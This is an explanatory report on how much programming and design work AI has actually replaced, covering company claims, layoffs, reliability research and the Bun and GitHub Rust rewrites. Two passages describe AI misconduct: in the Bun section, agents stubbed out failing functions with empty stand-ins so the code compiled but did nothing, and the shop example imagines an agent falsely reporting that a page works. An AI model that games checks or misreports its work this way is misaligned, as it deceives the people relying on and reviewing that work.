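# How far AI has replaced software and design work, and where its reliability falls short

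## What it means for AI to replace work

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write and repair software, draw illustrations, design logos and build websites. Until a few years ago, anyone who wanted these things had to make them or pay a programmer, illustrator or designer. AI's ability to do this work does not by itself determine whether it has replaced these people. A company can buy a very capable system and keep its whole staff, while a freelancer can lose most of their income to a mediocre system if customers aren't fussy. Replacement depends on how the work divides into pieces, how often the system gets a piece right, and what the people paying for the work decide to do.

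### Models, agents and benchmarks

The core of these systems is a generative model, a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of material and produces new material that follows them. Some models produce text, including program code; others produce images, video or sound. A model on its own takes a request and returns an output. It cannot open a file, run the code it has written or view the resulting web page.

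*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "agent" to mean an AI that makes plans, works through many steps with uncertain outcomes, and acts on its surroundings, for example by creating files or doing things on the web, with little or no human oversight. A layer of ordinary software called the scaffold turns a model into an agent. According to *PostTrainBench* (2026), a test of whether agents can train other AI models, the model reads the situation, plans and picks a tool, while the scaffold gives it access to the tools, keeps the loop running, handles permissions and compresses the record of earlier steps. Claude Code and Codex CLI, which many programmers use, are scaffolds.

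A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare one system with another. Benchmark scores can understate or overstate how useful a system is in practice. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) examines a benchmark of multimedia projects in which some agents worked on a Linux desktop. Photoshop does not run on Linux, so the agents had to use GIMP, a free image editor that Brand and Burnham consider less capable. A low score under those conditions partly reflects the tools the agents were given. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evaluation gap" in which benchmark results often seem to overstate practical usefulness because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. A typical benchmark provides one complete set of instructions and grades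 one set of outputs, so it doesn't test how a system responds when a client changes their mind.

### Tasks, jobs and occupations

A task is a piece of work with a recognisable result, such as fixing a bug or drawing an icon. A job is a set of tasks that one person does for pay, and an occupation is a group of jobs with similar tasks. A web designer's job might include drawing layouts, turning them into code, finding out what the client wants the site for, and taking calls when the site breaks.

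Much research on AI and employment starts by estimating "exposure", the degree to which AI could affect the tasks in an occupation. These estimates are a reasonable starting point, but as *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) points out, they do not by themselves establish that a firm will adopt AI, that it will hand a particular task to an AI system, or that anyone will lose a job.

AI can assist with work, meaning that a person still does the task but uses AI for part of it, or substitute for work, meaning that its output replaces human work somebody would otherwise have paid for. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish production steps that a person does by hand or with AI's help from steps that a firm fully automates as part of an unbroken run of AI steps. The same use of AI can be substitution in a single task and assistance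 in the job as a whole. If an agent writes all the tests for a program and a programmer does everything else, AI has substituted for the programmer in testing but assisted them in the job. Likewise, the claim that AI replaced an illustrator can be true of the drawing but not of the illustrator's whole job.

Bank tellers are the standard example of a job that survived the automation of one of its main tasks. Cash machines took over much of the handing out of cash, but teller numbers stayed level or rose slightly as the machines spread, according to figures gathered by the economist James Bessen that appear in Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015). This was probably in good part because banks were opening new branches, which needed staff. People who cite the example tend to leave out the later decline. The number of branches peaked in 2010 at more than 90,000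 and has since fallen by roughly 20,000, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* puts the fall in teller employment since 2010 at nearly 30%, and connects it with digital banking and mobile apps. Customers' demand for branches seems to have protected teller jobs until that demand fell.

Demand matters just as much for programmers and designers. Suppose ten designers each spend nine-tenths of their week on production work that AI takes over completely, and the remaining tenth takes as long as before. One designer can now do the remaining work of all ten. The other nine keep their jobs only if customers order ten times as much, or if the remaining work on each order takes far more human time than it used to.

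AI can take over some of a worker's tasks without replacing the worker. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans describes a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents and spends the time on strategy and understanding what the client wants. The service gets better and cheaper, and more people may buy it. But Gans also allows that there may be less legal work and fewer lawyers doing it. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) analyzes jobs whose tasks depend on each other, so that poor work on one reduces the value of the rest. When AI takes over some of these tasks, the worker can concentrate on the others, which become more valuable. In such jobs, exposure scores that add up the automatable tasks will overstate how many people AI displaces.

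Whether AI replaces a worker also depends on whether the employer can split the job into separate tasks. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) starts from the observation that labour markets price jobs, not tasks. In a weak bundle, a firm can cheaply separate one task and give it to AI, leaving a narrower job; if demand does not grow enough to compensate, the usual losses follow. In a strong bundle, the tasks cannot be separated, so AI improves the work and the person keeps the job. A summary of a talk on this research, from Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, gives radiology as an example of a strong bundle. Radiologists read scans, but they also talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide the hard cases. The specialty is among the best paid and is hiring at record levels, although the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that AI would displace radiologists.

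A job can disappear even when AI does only part of it. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) describes cases where the remaining tasks are too small or too intermittent to sustain a dedicated role. For example, a small publisher might have one staff illustrator. If AI makes the routine drawings, only half a day a week of choosing and correcting remains. That is too little for a staff job, so the art director takes it on and the illustrator's job disappears. Looking only at art directors would miss this loss. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows formally that the forces that hold a senior job together can preserve it while the less expert role that used to do the automated task disappears.

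Counting jobs also misses changes in pay, which can move in the opposite direction from employment. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two occupations that computers automated over the past four decades. Accounting clerks lost their simpler tasks, such as filing and basic arithmetic. Fewer people could do the remaining work, and wages rose by 39% while employment fell by 32%. Inventory clerks lost their more demanding tasks to scanners and tracking software, which left work that more people could do, so employment grew by 175% and wages fell by 13%. Machines took over part of the work in both occupations, but "replacement" describes neither change well.

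### Four conditions for substitution

For AI to substitute for paid human work on a task, four things have to hold:

1. The AI can produce the result.
2. The result meets the buyer's standard.
3. Someone can establish that it does, at an acceptable cost.
4. The buyer stops paying a person for it.

A demonstration, such as one in a company announcement, shows only that the AI could produce the result on that occasion.

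Suppose the owner of a bicycle repair shop wants a logo and a web page where customers can book a repair, and a freelance designer offers to make both for $600. The finished files that a client receives are called the deliverable. In this case, they are a logo that prints cleanly at any size and a web page that works.

The owner tries AI first. An image generator gives her a dozen logos in a few minutes, and an agent writes a booking page and puts it online. The AI can produce what she asked for, and a video of it doing so would be impressive.

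Whether the result is good enough depends on what she needs it for. If the generator returned the logo as a grid of pixels, the logo will look fine on a phone but blurred on a two-metre shop sign. That might not matter for a market stall. The booking page has to send confirmations, work on a small screen and never give two customers the same slot.

Then she has to check the work. She can judge the look of the logo at a glance, but not whether it comes too close to another company's trademark. The page is harder to judge. She makes one test booking and it goes through, but that test can't reveal a fault that appears only when two people press the button at the same moment. The agent may have told her that everything works, which would be a confident error if it doesn't. She could pay a programmer to look it over, and the time and money this takes is the checking cost. At $100 she still saves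 a lot compared with the designer's quote, but at $500 she saves very little, particularly if the programmer finds something to repair.

If the page passes, she may use it and turn the designer down, which is substitution. She may hire the designer anyway, because she wants someone to call when the page fails on a Saturday. If the designer then uses the same AI tools and finishes in a third of the time, that is assistance, though it may well lower what designers can charge. Or perhaps she would never have spent $600, and without AI would have painted a sign and taken bookings by phone. In that case AI has done two tasks that designers do for a living without replacing a designer.

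Buyers do seem to respond differently to different kinds of work. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, compared what people do in ChatGPT with what clients ask for on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Between early 2023 and early 2025, postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as postings overall, which fits with people drafting their own blog posts and product descriptions in ChatGPT. Video and animation gained ground relative to the rest of the marketplace. Graphic, editorial and presentation design, the category closest to the shop owner's logo, made up about 2% of the ChatGPT conversations in the sample and more than 10% of Upwork postings in the first half of 2026. One reading is that people do their own writing and still hire somebody when they want a finished product. But the two datasets do not follow the same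 buyers, and Chin and colleagues say that this limits what they can establish about substitution. ChatGPT is also only one tool, and someone who makes logos in a dedicated image generator does not appear in the data at all. (The researchers work for OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT, and for Upwork, so both employers have an interest in the answer.)

### Reliability

The shop owner needed only one working page, but a studio that builds fifty booking pages a year needs reliability, which means repeated success on both the same task and ordinary variations of it. After building a good page for the bicycle shop, a reliable agent will build another good one tomorrow from the same instructions. It will also build a good page for a hair salon with two chairs and different opening hours.

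Reliability is separate from capability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide reliability into consistency over repeated runs, robustness to small changes, whether an agent's confidence predicts its failures, and how much damage those failures do. An agent that handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan" lacks robustness, even if it is otherwise capable. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

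An average success rate doesn't show how consistently an agent performs each task. Two agents could each succeed half the time, one by always succeeding on the same half of the tasks and the other by having an even chance on every task. A studio could learn which tasks to trust to the first agent, but it would have to check every result from the second. Real agents fall somewhere in between. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent running Anthropic's Sonnet model attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 24 of them at least once, but only 12 every time. A recording of one success would not show whether the agent passes that task every time.

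Unreliable AI can still replace a person when its output is easy to check. The owner can reject eleven bad logos at a glance and keep the twelfth. She can't choose a booking page this way unless she can tell which ones work properly.

AI doesn't have to be perfect to replace work. Designers misread briefs and programmers ship bugs, so the fair comparison is with the work the buyer would otherwise have got. Some benchmarks use this comparison. In GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark with tasks from 44 occupations, experts compare the AI's output with a professional's work on the same task. Brand and Burnham report that by February 2026, the best model's output won 60% of these comparisons outright and tied in another 14%. Newer models have come out since. However, the tasks came with all the relevant information and the experts compared only finished files, so the results don't show whether a freelancer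 or an AI system is better at finding out what a client wants, or at noticing on a Saturday that the booking page has stopped working.

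## What companies say AI has replaced

Companies that say AI has taken over some of their work usually cite a figure, such as the share of their code that AI writes, the number of people they have laid off because of AI, or the money they no longer spend on images and agencies. None of these figures directly measures how much work AI has replaced, though some come closer than others.

### Shares of code written by AI

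AI generated 25% of Google's new code in 2024, 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Snap, which makes Snapchat, reached 65% the same month. Reports differ on what Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025. Fortune (2026) reports him saying that AI was generating about 30% of the code at Microsoft, while TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports him saying that AI wrote 20% to 30% of the code in some projects. If only some projects were that high, the share for the whole company could have been well below 30%.

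Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and sells them to programmers, has explained its number more fully. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the code merged into the company's codebase (added to the shared program, usually after a review) at more than 80% as of May 2026. Anthropic's leaders have publicly said 90% or more, largely because they also counted scripts and experimental code. The lower figure is probably conservative, because Anthropic's records miss some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include code that other software generated automatically.

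Anyone measuring how much code AI writes must also decide whether to credit the programmer or the tool when autocomplete finishes a line that the programmer began. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of 129,134 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, looked for agents by the explicit traces they tend to leave, such as a credit as co-author of a change. Autocomplete usually leaves no such traces, so this method misses it. Counting accepted suggestions includes autocomplete, but it also includes suggestions that the programmer later rewrote.

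Deleted code also complicates the count. If an agent writes 500 lines on Monday and replaces them with 500 better ones on Thursday, it has written 1,000 lines of new code, but the program is only 500 lines longer. IT Brief UK quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, describing the 75% as "AI-generated and approved by engineers", which doesn't explain how Google treats autocomplete or deleted lines.

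Surveys define the share differently again, so their percentages can't be meaningfully averaged with Google's. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) sets Google's figure beside two of them. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed people who write or manage code and already used AI at work. It asked how much of the code they contributed in 2025 was "generated or significantly assisted" by AI, and the average answer was 42%. New Relic, which sells monitoring software, asked 200 American managers about their organizations' weekly output, and 67% chose a range of 51% to 75%. That question also covered code that AI had significantly refactored, meaning reorganized without changing what it does.

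Some companies report only how many people use the tools. OpenAI says that nearly 98% of its employees use its Codex agents, up from roughly 40%. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, points out that this figure comes entirely from OpenAI, which sells Codex. An employee who uses an agent once a week to tidy a spreadsheet could count towards such a figure as much as one who has stopped writing code.

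### Why 90% of the lines is not 90% of the work

The share of lines written by AI, even if counted perfectly, doesn't measure how much of the work AI does. Suppose a new feature takes a programmer ten hours: three to work out what customers need and how the feature fits the rest of the program, four to write the code, and three to test and review it. If AI writes 90% of the lines and saves 90% of the writing time, the programmer finishes in 6.4 hours, about 1.6 times as fast. But the remaining lines are probably the hard ones. If they account for half the writing time, AI saves only two hours and the programmer is 1.25 times as fast. Reading unfamiliar code could take back some of the time saved. AI may also speed up the planning and testing, which would increase the gain, but the share of lines doesn't measure that either.

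AI also makes it easy to produce code of little value. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an autumn 2025 analysis by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that such code raises AI's share of the total while only slightly increasing useful output. Its author guessed that engineers whose code was 90% AI-written would be less than twice as productive.

That guess now looks low for Anthropic, although the evidence is weak. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, a figure the company says almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people from its research teams, the median respondent estimated they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because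 developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Some of the additional code does work that no one would have paid a person to do. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a human would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic says the work would not have been done otherwise, so Claude did not replace a programmer.

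Outside the AI companies, AI tools have made coding more productive, but the gains have not fully turned into more software or fewer staff. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found this for both assistants and agents by comparing 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. With agents, the obstacle was review, because reviewers took longer and sent more changes back for revision. Review is also a bottleneck at Anthropic.

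### Amodei's forecast

On March 10, 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. In twelve months, he said, it might be writing "essentially all of the code" (transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Council on Foreign Relations, 2025). He did not say whose code he meant. He expected programmers to keep deciding what an application was for, how to design it and whether the design was secure, at least until AI could do those things too.

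The six months in Dario Amodei's forecast ended in September 2025. According to ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development*, the forecast had not come true, though AI's share across industries would be extremely hard to measure. But in October, Amodei told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether this meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said this was true on many teams, but not uniformly. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* changed "many teams" to "most teams", and its headline didn't mention teams.

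Redwood Research used Amodei's public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees to estimate that AI was writing about 50% of the company's merged code. Only a minority of teams had reached 90%. The share would be closer to 90% if it included every script that someone ran once and threw away, but few people would understand the forecast that way. Anthropic's later figure fits the estimate reasonably well, though the estimate is not a measurement. Redwood Research expected Anthropic to reach 90% nine to fifteen months after the forecast, between December 2025 and June 2026, and Anthropic's conservative count for May 2026 was above 80%. Amodei's forecast was probably off by several months even at Anthropic, where it had the best chance of being right.

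The forecast was much further off for software in general. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) tracked pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, in a million open-source repositories. The share with an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. GitHub's own figures are higher. In March 2026, when AI was supposed to be writing essentially everything, 17% of pull requests on the site began as an agent's draft, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). By September the share was above 40%. These figures are shares of changes rather than lines of code, and they leave out autocomplete, so AI's share of all code could be quite different. The forecast missed its dates, but agents' share of pull requests was still rising quickly in 2026.

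Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* quotes Amodei as saying that a company usually needs just as many engineers if Claude writes 90% of its code. He said they can edit, write the hardest 10% or supervise several models. Other chief executives have decided that they need far fewer people.

### Layoffs attributed to AI

In February 2026 Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, announced that it would cut over 4,000 jobs from a workforce of more than 10,000. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders that a significantly smaller team using the company's AI tools could "do more and do it better". Fortune (2026) reported that Block's shares rose more than 20% before the market opened the next day. Dorsey also predicted that most companies would make similar cuts within a year (Angelo, 2026, *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly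 half of his staff*).

AI was probably not the only reason for the cuts. Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its stock lagged, and it had already made rolling job cuts, as Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) notes. Less than three weeks before the announcement, Mascarenhas and Mason (2026) reported in *Dorsey’s Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* that Block was warning hundreds of employees that they might lose their jobs in annual performance reviews. The company had also grown very quickly, from roughly 3,835 employees in 2019 to about 13,000 at its 2023 peak, according to the financial news site Parameter. With just under 6,000 people left, it is still about 50% larger than it was before the pandemic.

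But over-hiring doesn't fully explain the layoffs either. A company that wanted only to correct a hiring mistake could have continued with cuts of up to 10%. Block had also invested heavily in AI, including its own agent, Goose. American Banker's *Block's AI-driven staff purge comes with a warning* points out that Dorsey's letter called 2025 "a strong year", which makes it harder to read the layoffs as a response to poor results. Most likely, Block had more staff than it wanted and Dorsey believed AI would let it run with even fewer. The size of the layoff doesn't show whether AI was already doing the work of the people who left.

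Oracle's case is less clear. The company cut 21,000 jobs in 2026 "due to increased investment in AI", in the words of The Irish Times (2026). That could mean that AI now does the work, or that Oracle cut jobs to pay for AI, in which case people lost their jobs because of AI but were not replaced by it. A former employee told the newspaper that Oracle had pressed staff to use AI and was "using us to train something" that would replace them. She is in a legal dispute with the company, which did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

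Semafor reports that Snap cut planned headcount immediately after reaching 65% AI-generated code. Layoff counts leave out this kind of substitution because cancelling a planned hire doesn't put anyone out of a job. The timing suggests that AI may have contributed to Snap's decision, but companies also cut hiring plans for many other reasons.

#### Is AI a pretext?

Critics call it "AI-washing" when a company blames AI for layoffs it would have made anyway. In a January 2026 briefing, the research firm Oxford Economics argued that firms did not seem to be replacing workers with AI on a significant scale. It suspected that some were presenting layoffs caused by past over-hiring as good news (Fortune, 2026). In the first eleven months of 2025, American employers blamed AI for 55,000 announced job cuts, or 4.5% of the total, and market and economic conditions for 245,000. These figures come from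 the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tallies announced cuts and the reasons employers give (Fortune, 2026).

Those proportions are now out of date. By August 2026, Challenger had linked more than 180,000 corporate job losses to AI since May 2023, 112,000 of them in 2026, The Irish Times reports. In July, AI was the reason companies cited most often for job cuts, for the fifth month in a row. These figures weaken the argument that AI layoffs are too few to matter. They do much less to rebut the claim that companies use AI as a pretext, because Challenger's tally depends on the reasons employers give. The tally would rise if AI were replacing more people, but also if more executives blamed AI in the hope of a share-price reaction like Block's.

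The word "pretext" also covers two kinds of layoffs, both of which the market research firm Forrester calls "AI-washing." Some layoffs have other causes, while others come too early, in anticipation of gains from AI that haven't arrived (Fortune, 2026). Executives who make the second kind may be sincere. IBTimes UK's *The 'Dirty Secret' Behind AI Layoffs* reports that Forrester found some companies had to quietly rehire for roles because the tools could not do the work reliably. Forrester still expects AI to eliminate millions of jobs.

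Evidence that companies rarely publish could settle the dispute in a particular case. If AI replaced the workers, the company should produce at least as much work without them, and the cuts should fall mainly on teams whose tasks AI had already taken over. If the company was correcting earlier over-hiring, the cuts should fall just as heavily on teams that hardly use AI. If it cut jobs before AI could do the work, it should soon be hiring again or paying contractors.

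### Savings on creative work

Companies publish fewer numbers about design and illustration. According to IT Brief UK, Pichai said that teams launching Gemini in Chrome used Google's models to make thousands of versions of creative assets, and that this cut turnaround time by 70% and increased conversions by 20%. Companies rarely pay a studio for thousands of versions of an advertisement, so most of these probably didn't replace work that people would otherwise have done. The faster turnaround is more likely to have saved paid hours of work.

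In May 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that generative AI was saving it about $10 million a year in marketing. Around $6 million of this came from producing images with generators such as Midjourney and DALL-E. The other $4 million came from spending 25% less on outside suppliers, including translation, production and social media agencies. Klarna said it had made more than 1,000 images with AI in the first three months of 2024 and had cut the time to develop an image from six weeks to seven days.

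This measures substitution more directly than a share of code does, because Klarna was describing payments it had stopped making. If the $6 million is an annual figure and Klarna kept making about 1,000 images a quarter, the saving is roughly $1,500 an image, which is believable for a commissioned photograph or illustration. But Klarna also said it was running more campaigns, so it might never have commissioned some of those images. The supplier figure combines design with translation and other services, so it doesn't show how much work illustrators or design studios lost. The savings also don't show how much time Klarna's own staff spent choosing and correcting images.

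Klarna later backtracked on customer service. In February 2024 it said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. This is good evidence that the company overestimated how much customer service it could hand to AI, but not that its marketing images were poor or that it went back to its agencies. A marketing team can reject a bad image before publishing it, whereas a chatbot's bad answer goes straight to the customer.

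### What each type of claim establishes

To show substitution, a company would have to add evidence about the work it would otherwise have paid people to do.

| Type of claim | What it establishes | What further evidence would show substitution |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes a given share of the code (Google, Anthropic, Microsoft) | AI produces much of the text of programs, under that company's way of counting | The same software output from fewer paid hours, including time spent on review and repair |
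| A given share of staff use AI agents (OpenAI) | People have adopted the tool | Which tasks people have stopped doing, and whether the company cut or redirected their paid hours |
| Layoffs because of AI (Block, Oracle) | People lost jobs, and the employer gave AI as a reason | AI doing the former employees' tasks to the same standard, with no later rehiring or outsourcing |
| Fewer planned hires (Snap) | The company expects to need fewer people than it did before | Growth in output without the hires, compared with similar companies that use less AI |
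| Lower spending on images and agencies (Klarna) | The company pays outside suppliers less | A list of commissions that AI replaced, the staff time spent on the AI versions, and spending that stays down |
| More versions and faster turnaround (Google's marketing) | AI increases the volume and speed of production | Proof that the company would otherwise have paid people to make the same material |

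## Programming tasks that coding agents complete

Unlike AI's share of a company's code, detailed accounts of individual projects can show which tasks agents can finish and how people know the results work. In 2026 agents translated two very large programs into another programming language and proved that parts of 123 software libraries cannot crash. In each case the agents had something to check their work against from the start, which probably mattered as much as the models' skill at writing code.

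### The working loop

A coding agent changes a program, checks what the change did, and repeats. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix the bicycle shop's booking page, which sometimes gives two customers the same slot. The agent works in the repository, the folder that holds the program's files and their history.

1. It searches the repository for the code that saves bookings and reads the relevant files.
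2. It plans a change. The page checks that a slot is free and then saves the booking, so two people who press the button together can both pass the check. The plan is to make the database refuse a second booking for any slot.
3. It edits the files.
4. It runs the tests, which are small programs that use part of the software and compare the result with the right answer. It also adds a test that makes two bookings at the same moment.
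5. It reads the failures. The new test passes, but an old one now fails, because a customer who changes the details of a booking collides with their own earlier entry.
6. It revises the plan and goes round again until the tests pass or it runs out of time or budget. Then it submits a pull request, usually for a person to review.

If the agent stopped after the third step, a customer might be the first to find the new fault. Agents don't use tools for every request, since some requests are only questions. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that in the week before June 11, 2026, 60.3% of turns in OpenAI's Codex used at least one outside tool, compared with 21.9% in ChatGPT.

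Tests make the loop much more effective because the agent can use each error they catch to work out what to fix next. Suppose a change has ten parts and the agent gets each part right 90% of the time. Without tests, it gets all ten right only about 35% of the time. If tests expose every mistake and the agent repairs 90% of them on a second try, the same model gets each part right 99% of the time and the whole change right about 90% of the time. Real tests help less than this because they miss some mistakes and an agent may fail twice for the same reason.

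The compiler, which turns source code into a program that a computer can run, gives similar feedback by rejecting code that breaks the rules of the language. Tests that existed before the agent started have a further advantage, because the agent's misunderstandings can't have influenced them. An agent that misreads a request and then writes both the code and the tests can make the same mistake in both, and the tests will still pass.

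### Bun: from Zig to Rust in 11 days

Rewriting a working program has a bad reputation among programmers because it can take years and may give customers nothing new. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) argues that AI has changed the economics of rewrites, and lists Shopify, X and Discord among the companies that have recently taken on large ones.

The best documented case is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its developers wrote it mostly in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to release memory when the program has finished with it. Forgetting to do this wastes memory, and doing it twice can crash the program. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. In May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude agents to translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, a process that Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes in detail.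 (Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner works for the company whose model did the translating.)

The agents had the Zig program to refer to and about 60,000 tests, which make nearly 1.4 million checks on Linux. The tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript that Bun runs, so they worked on the Rust version too.

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Other agents traced how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448 files, with up to 64 working at once. One agent wrote each file, and two others checked it for mistakes without access to the first agent's reasoning.

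None of the translated code worked at first. At one point the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents sorted by component and worked through. Then they did the same with crashes and failing tests. Two days after the first run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the code 11 days after the start, once every test passed on all six platforms.

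For most of that time Sumner watched the agents and corrected their instructions rather than their code. About two minutes into the full translation, agents that shared a copy of the repository began running commands that interfered with each other's work, so Sumner banned those commands. Later, when Sumner asked the agents to get every component to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which compiled but left the work undone. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. Before merging, Sumner also checked that the tests were really running.

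The AI usage would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's listed prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. If each cost $250,000 a year, doing the work by hand would have cost about four and a half times as much as the AI usage. This comparison somewhat overstates the savings from using agents, because it leaves out Sumner's time and all the review and repair after the merge.

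By July the team had found and fixed 19 faults that the port had introduced and the tests had missed. Most were in code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig program carried out a necessary step inside an assertion, a line that checks whether an assumption holds. Zig always ran the step, but the Rust version ran it only in the builds that developers use for debugging, so the fault appeared only in the finished program that users ran.

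Even so, the Rust version works well enough for wide use. Anthropic has shipped it inside Claude Code since June 17, 2026, and Sumner says that hardly anyone noticed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed that it was there by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside an installed copy of Claude Code.

### GitHub's Copilot agent software

GitHub translated the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust. The result is about as large as the new Bun, at more than 800,000 lines, but the work took about 14.5 weeks, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Unlike Bun, GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout. It replaced the old program in stages, using an interface that let the Rust and TypeScript parts work together. GitHub used the old program as the reference for the new one and checked the changes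 with automated tests and human review.

Engineer's Codex reports that one engineer, supported by a team, led most of the work of rewriting the GitHub Copilot runtime in Rust. The engineer estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) notes that headlines credited the rewrite to one engineer and $120,000 worth of AI usage. That is roughly right but omits the team. The AI usage comes to about 15 cents per line of Rust, compared with about 21 cents for Bun.

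GitHub divided the rewrite into 128 pull requests averaging more than 6,000 lines each, and the total came to about 55,000 lines a week. A few reviewers could not read that much code closely and do anything else, so human review can't have worked as it does for an ordinary change. Much of the confidence in the result must have come from the tests and from running the new parts inside a product people were already using.

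### Proofs for 123 libraries

A test shows that a program works on the inputs tried, while formal verification proves mathematically that the program meets a specification on every input the specification covers. Few projects have used formal verification because it takes so long. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system.

In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are ready-made code that other programs use. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude had to repair some of the libraries before it could prove anything about them, and how it found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* that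 the proofs total 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library.

Nobody needs to read the proofs, because a small program called a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction*, ten months before the announcement, that this makes writing proofs one of the best uses for language models. If a model makes up an invalid step, the checker rejects the proof and the agent has to try again.

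The specifications came from existing fuzz tests in Google's OSS-Fuzz project. These tests feed a library huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether any of them makes it crash. Claude proved that 239 of these test programs would exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on every input smaller than 64 MB. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the guarantee holds for a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

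This is a strong guarantee, but only that the program won't crash. A library for resizing photographs could turn every picture black and still pass. The checker can confirm that Claude proved the theorem, but a person has to decide whether it is the right theorem to prove.

### What people delegate to Codex

Few programmers will ever run 64 agents at once. OpenAI's usage data gives a better idea of what people ordinarily ask agents to do, although Johnston and colleagues are all OpenAI employees or contractors.

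The number of people using Codex each week grew more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026, from a low base. Among people who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days, fewer than 1% of those with personal accounts and 17.3% of those with business accounts had used Codex. Most requests to Codex involved software. Users had it write code, explain existing programs, test changes, set up computers and manage repositories.

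The requests also became larger. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual Codex users made at least one request that would have taken an experienced person more than eight hours. By May 2026 the share was 25.6%. Over the same period, the share who made at least one request of an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

These durations are estimates by another AI model, gpt-5-mini. Johnston and colleagues took a random 0.1% sample of individual accounts whose owners had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. They had the model estimate how many minutes of active work each request would take an experienced person without AI, excluding time spent waiting for approvals or for software to build. They checked the method on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. The estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers and 0.69 with the site's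 difficulty scores.

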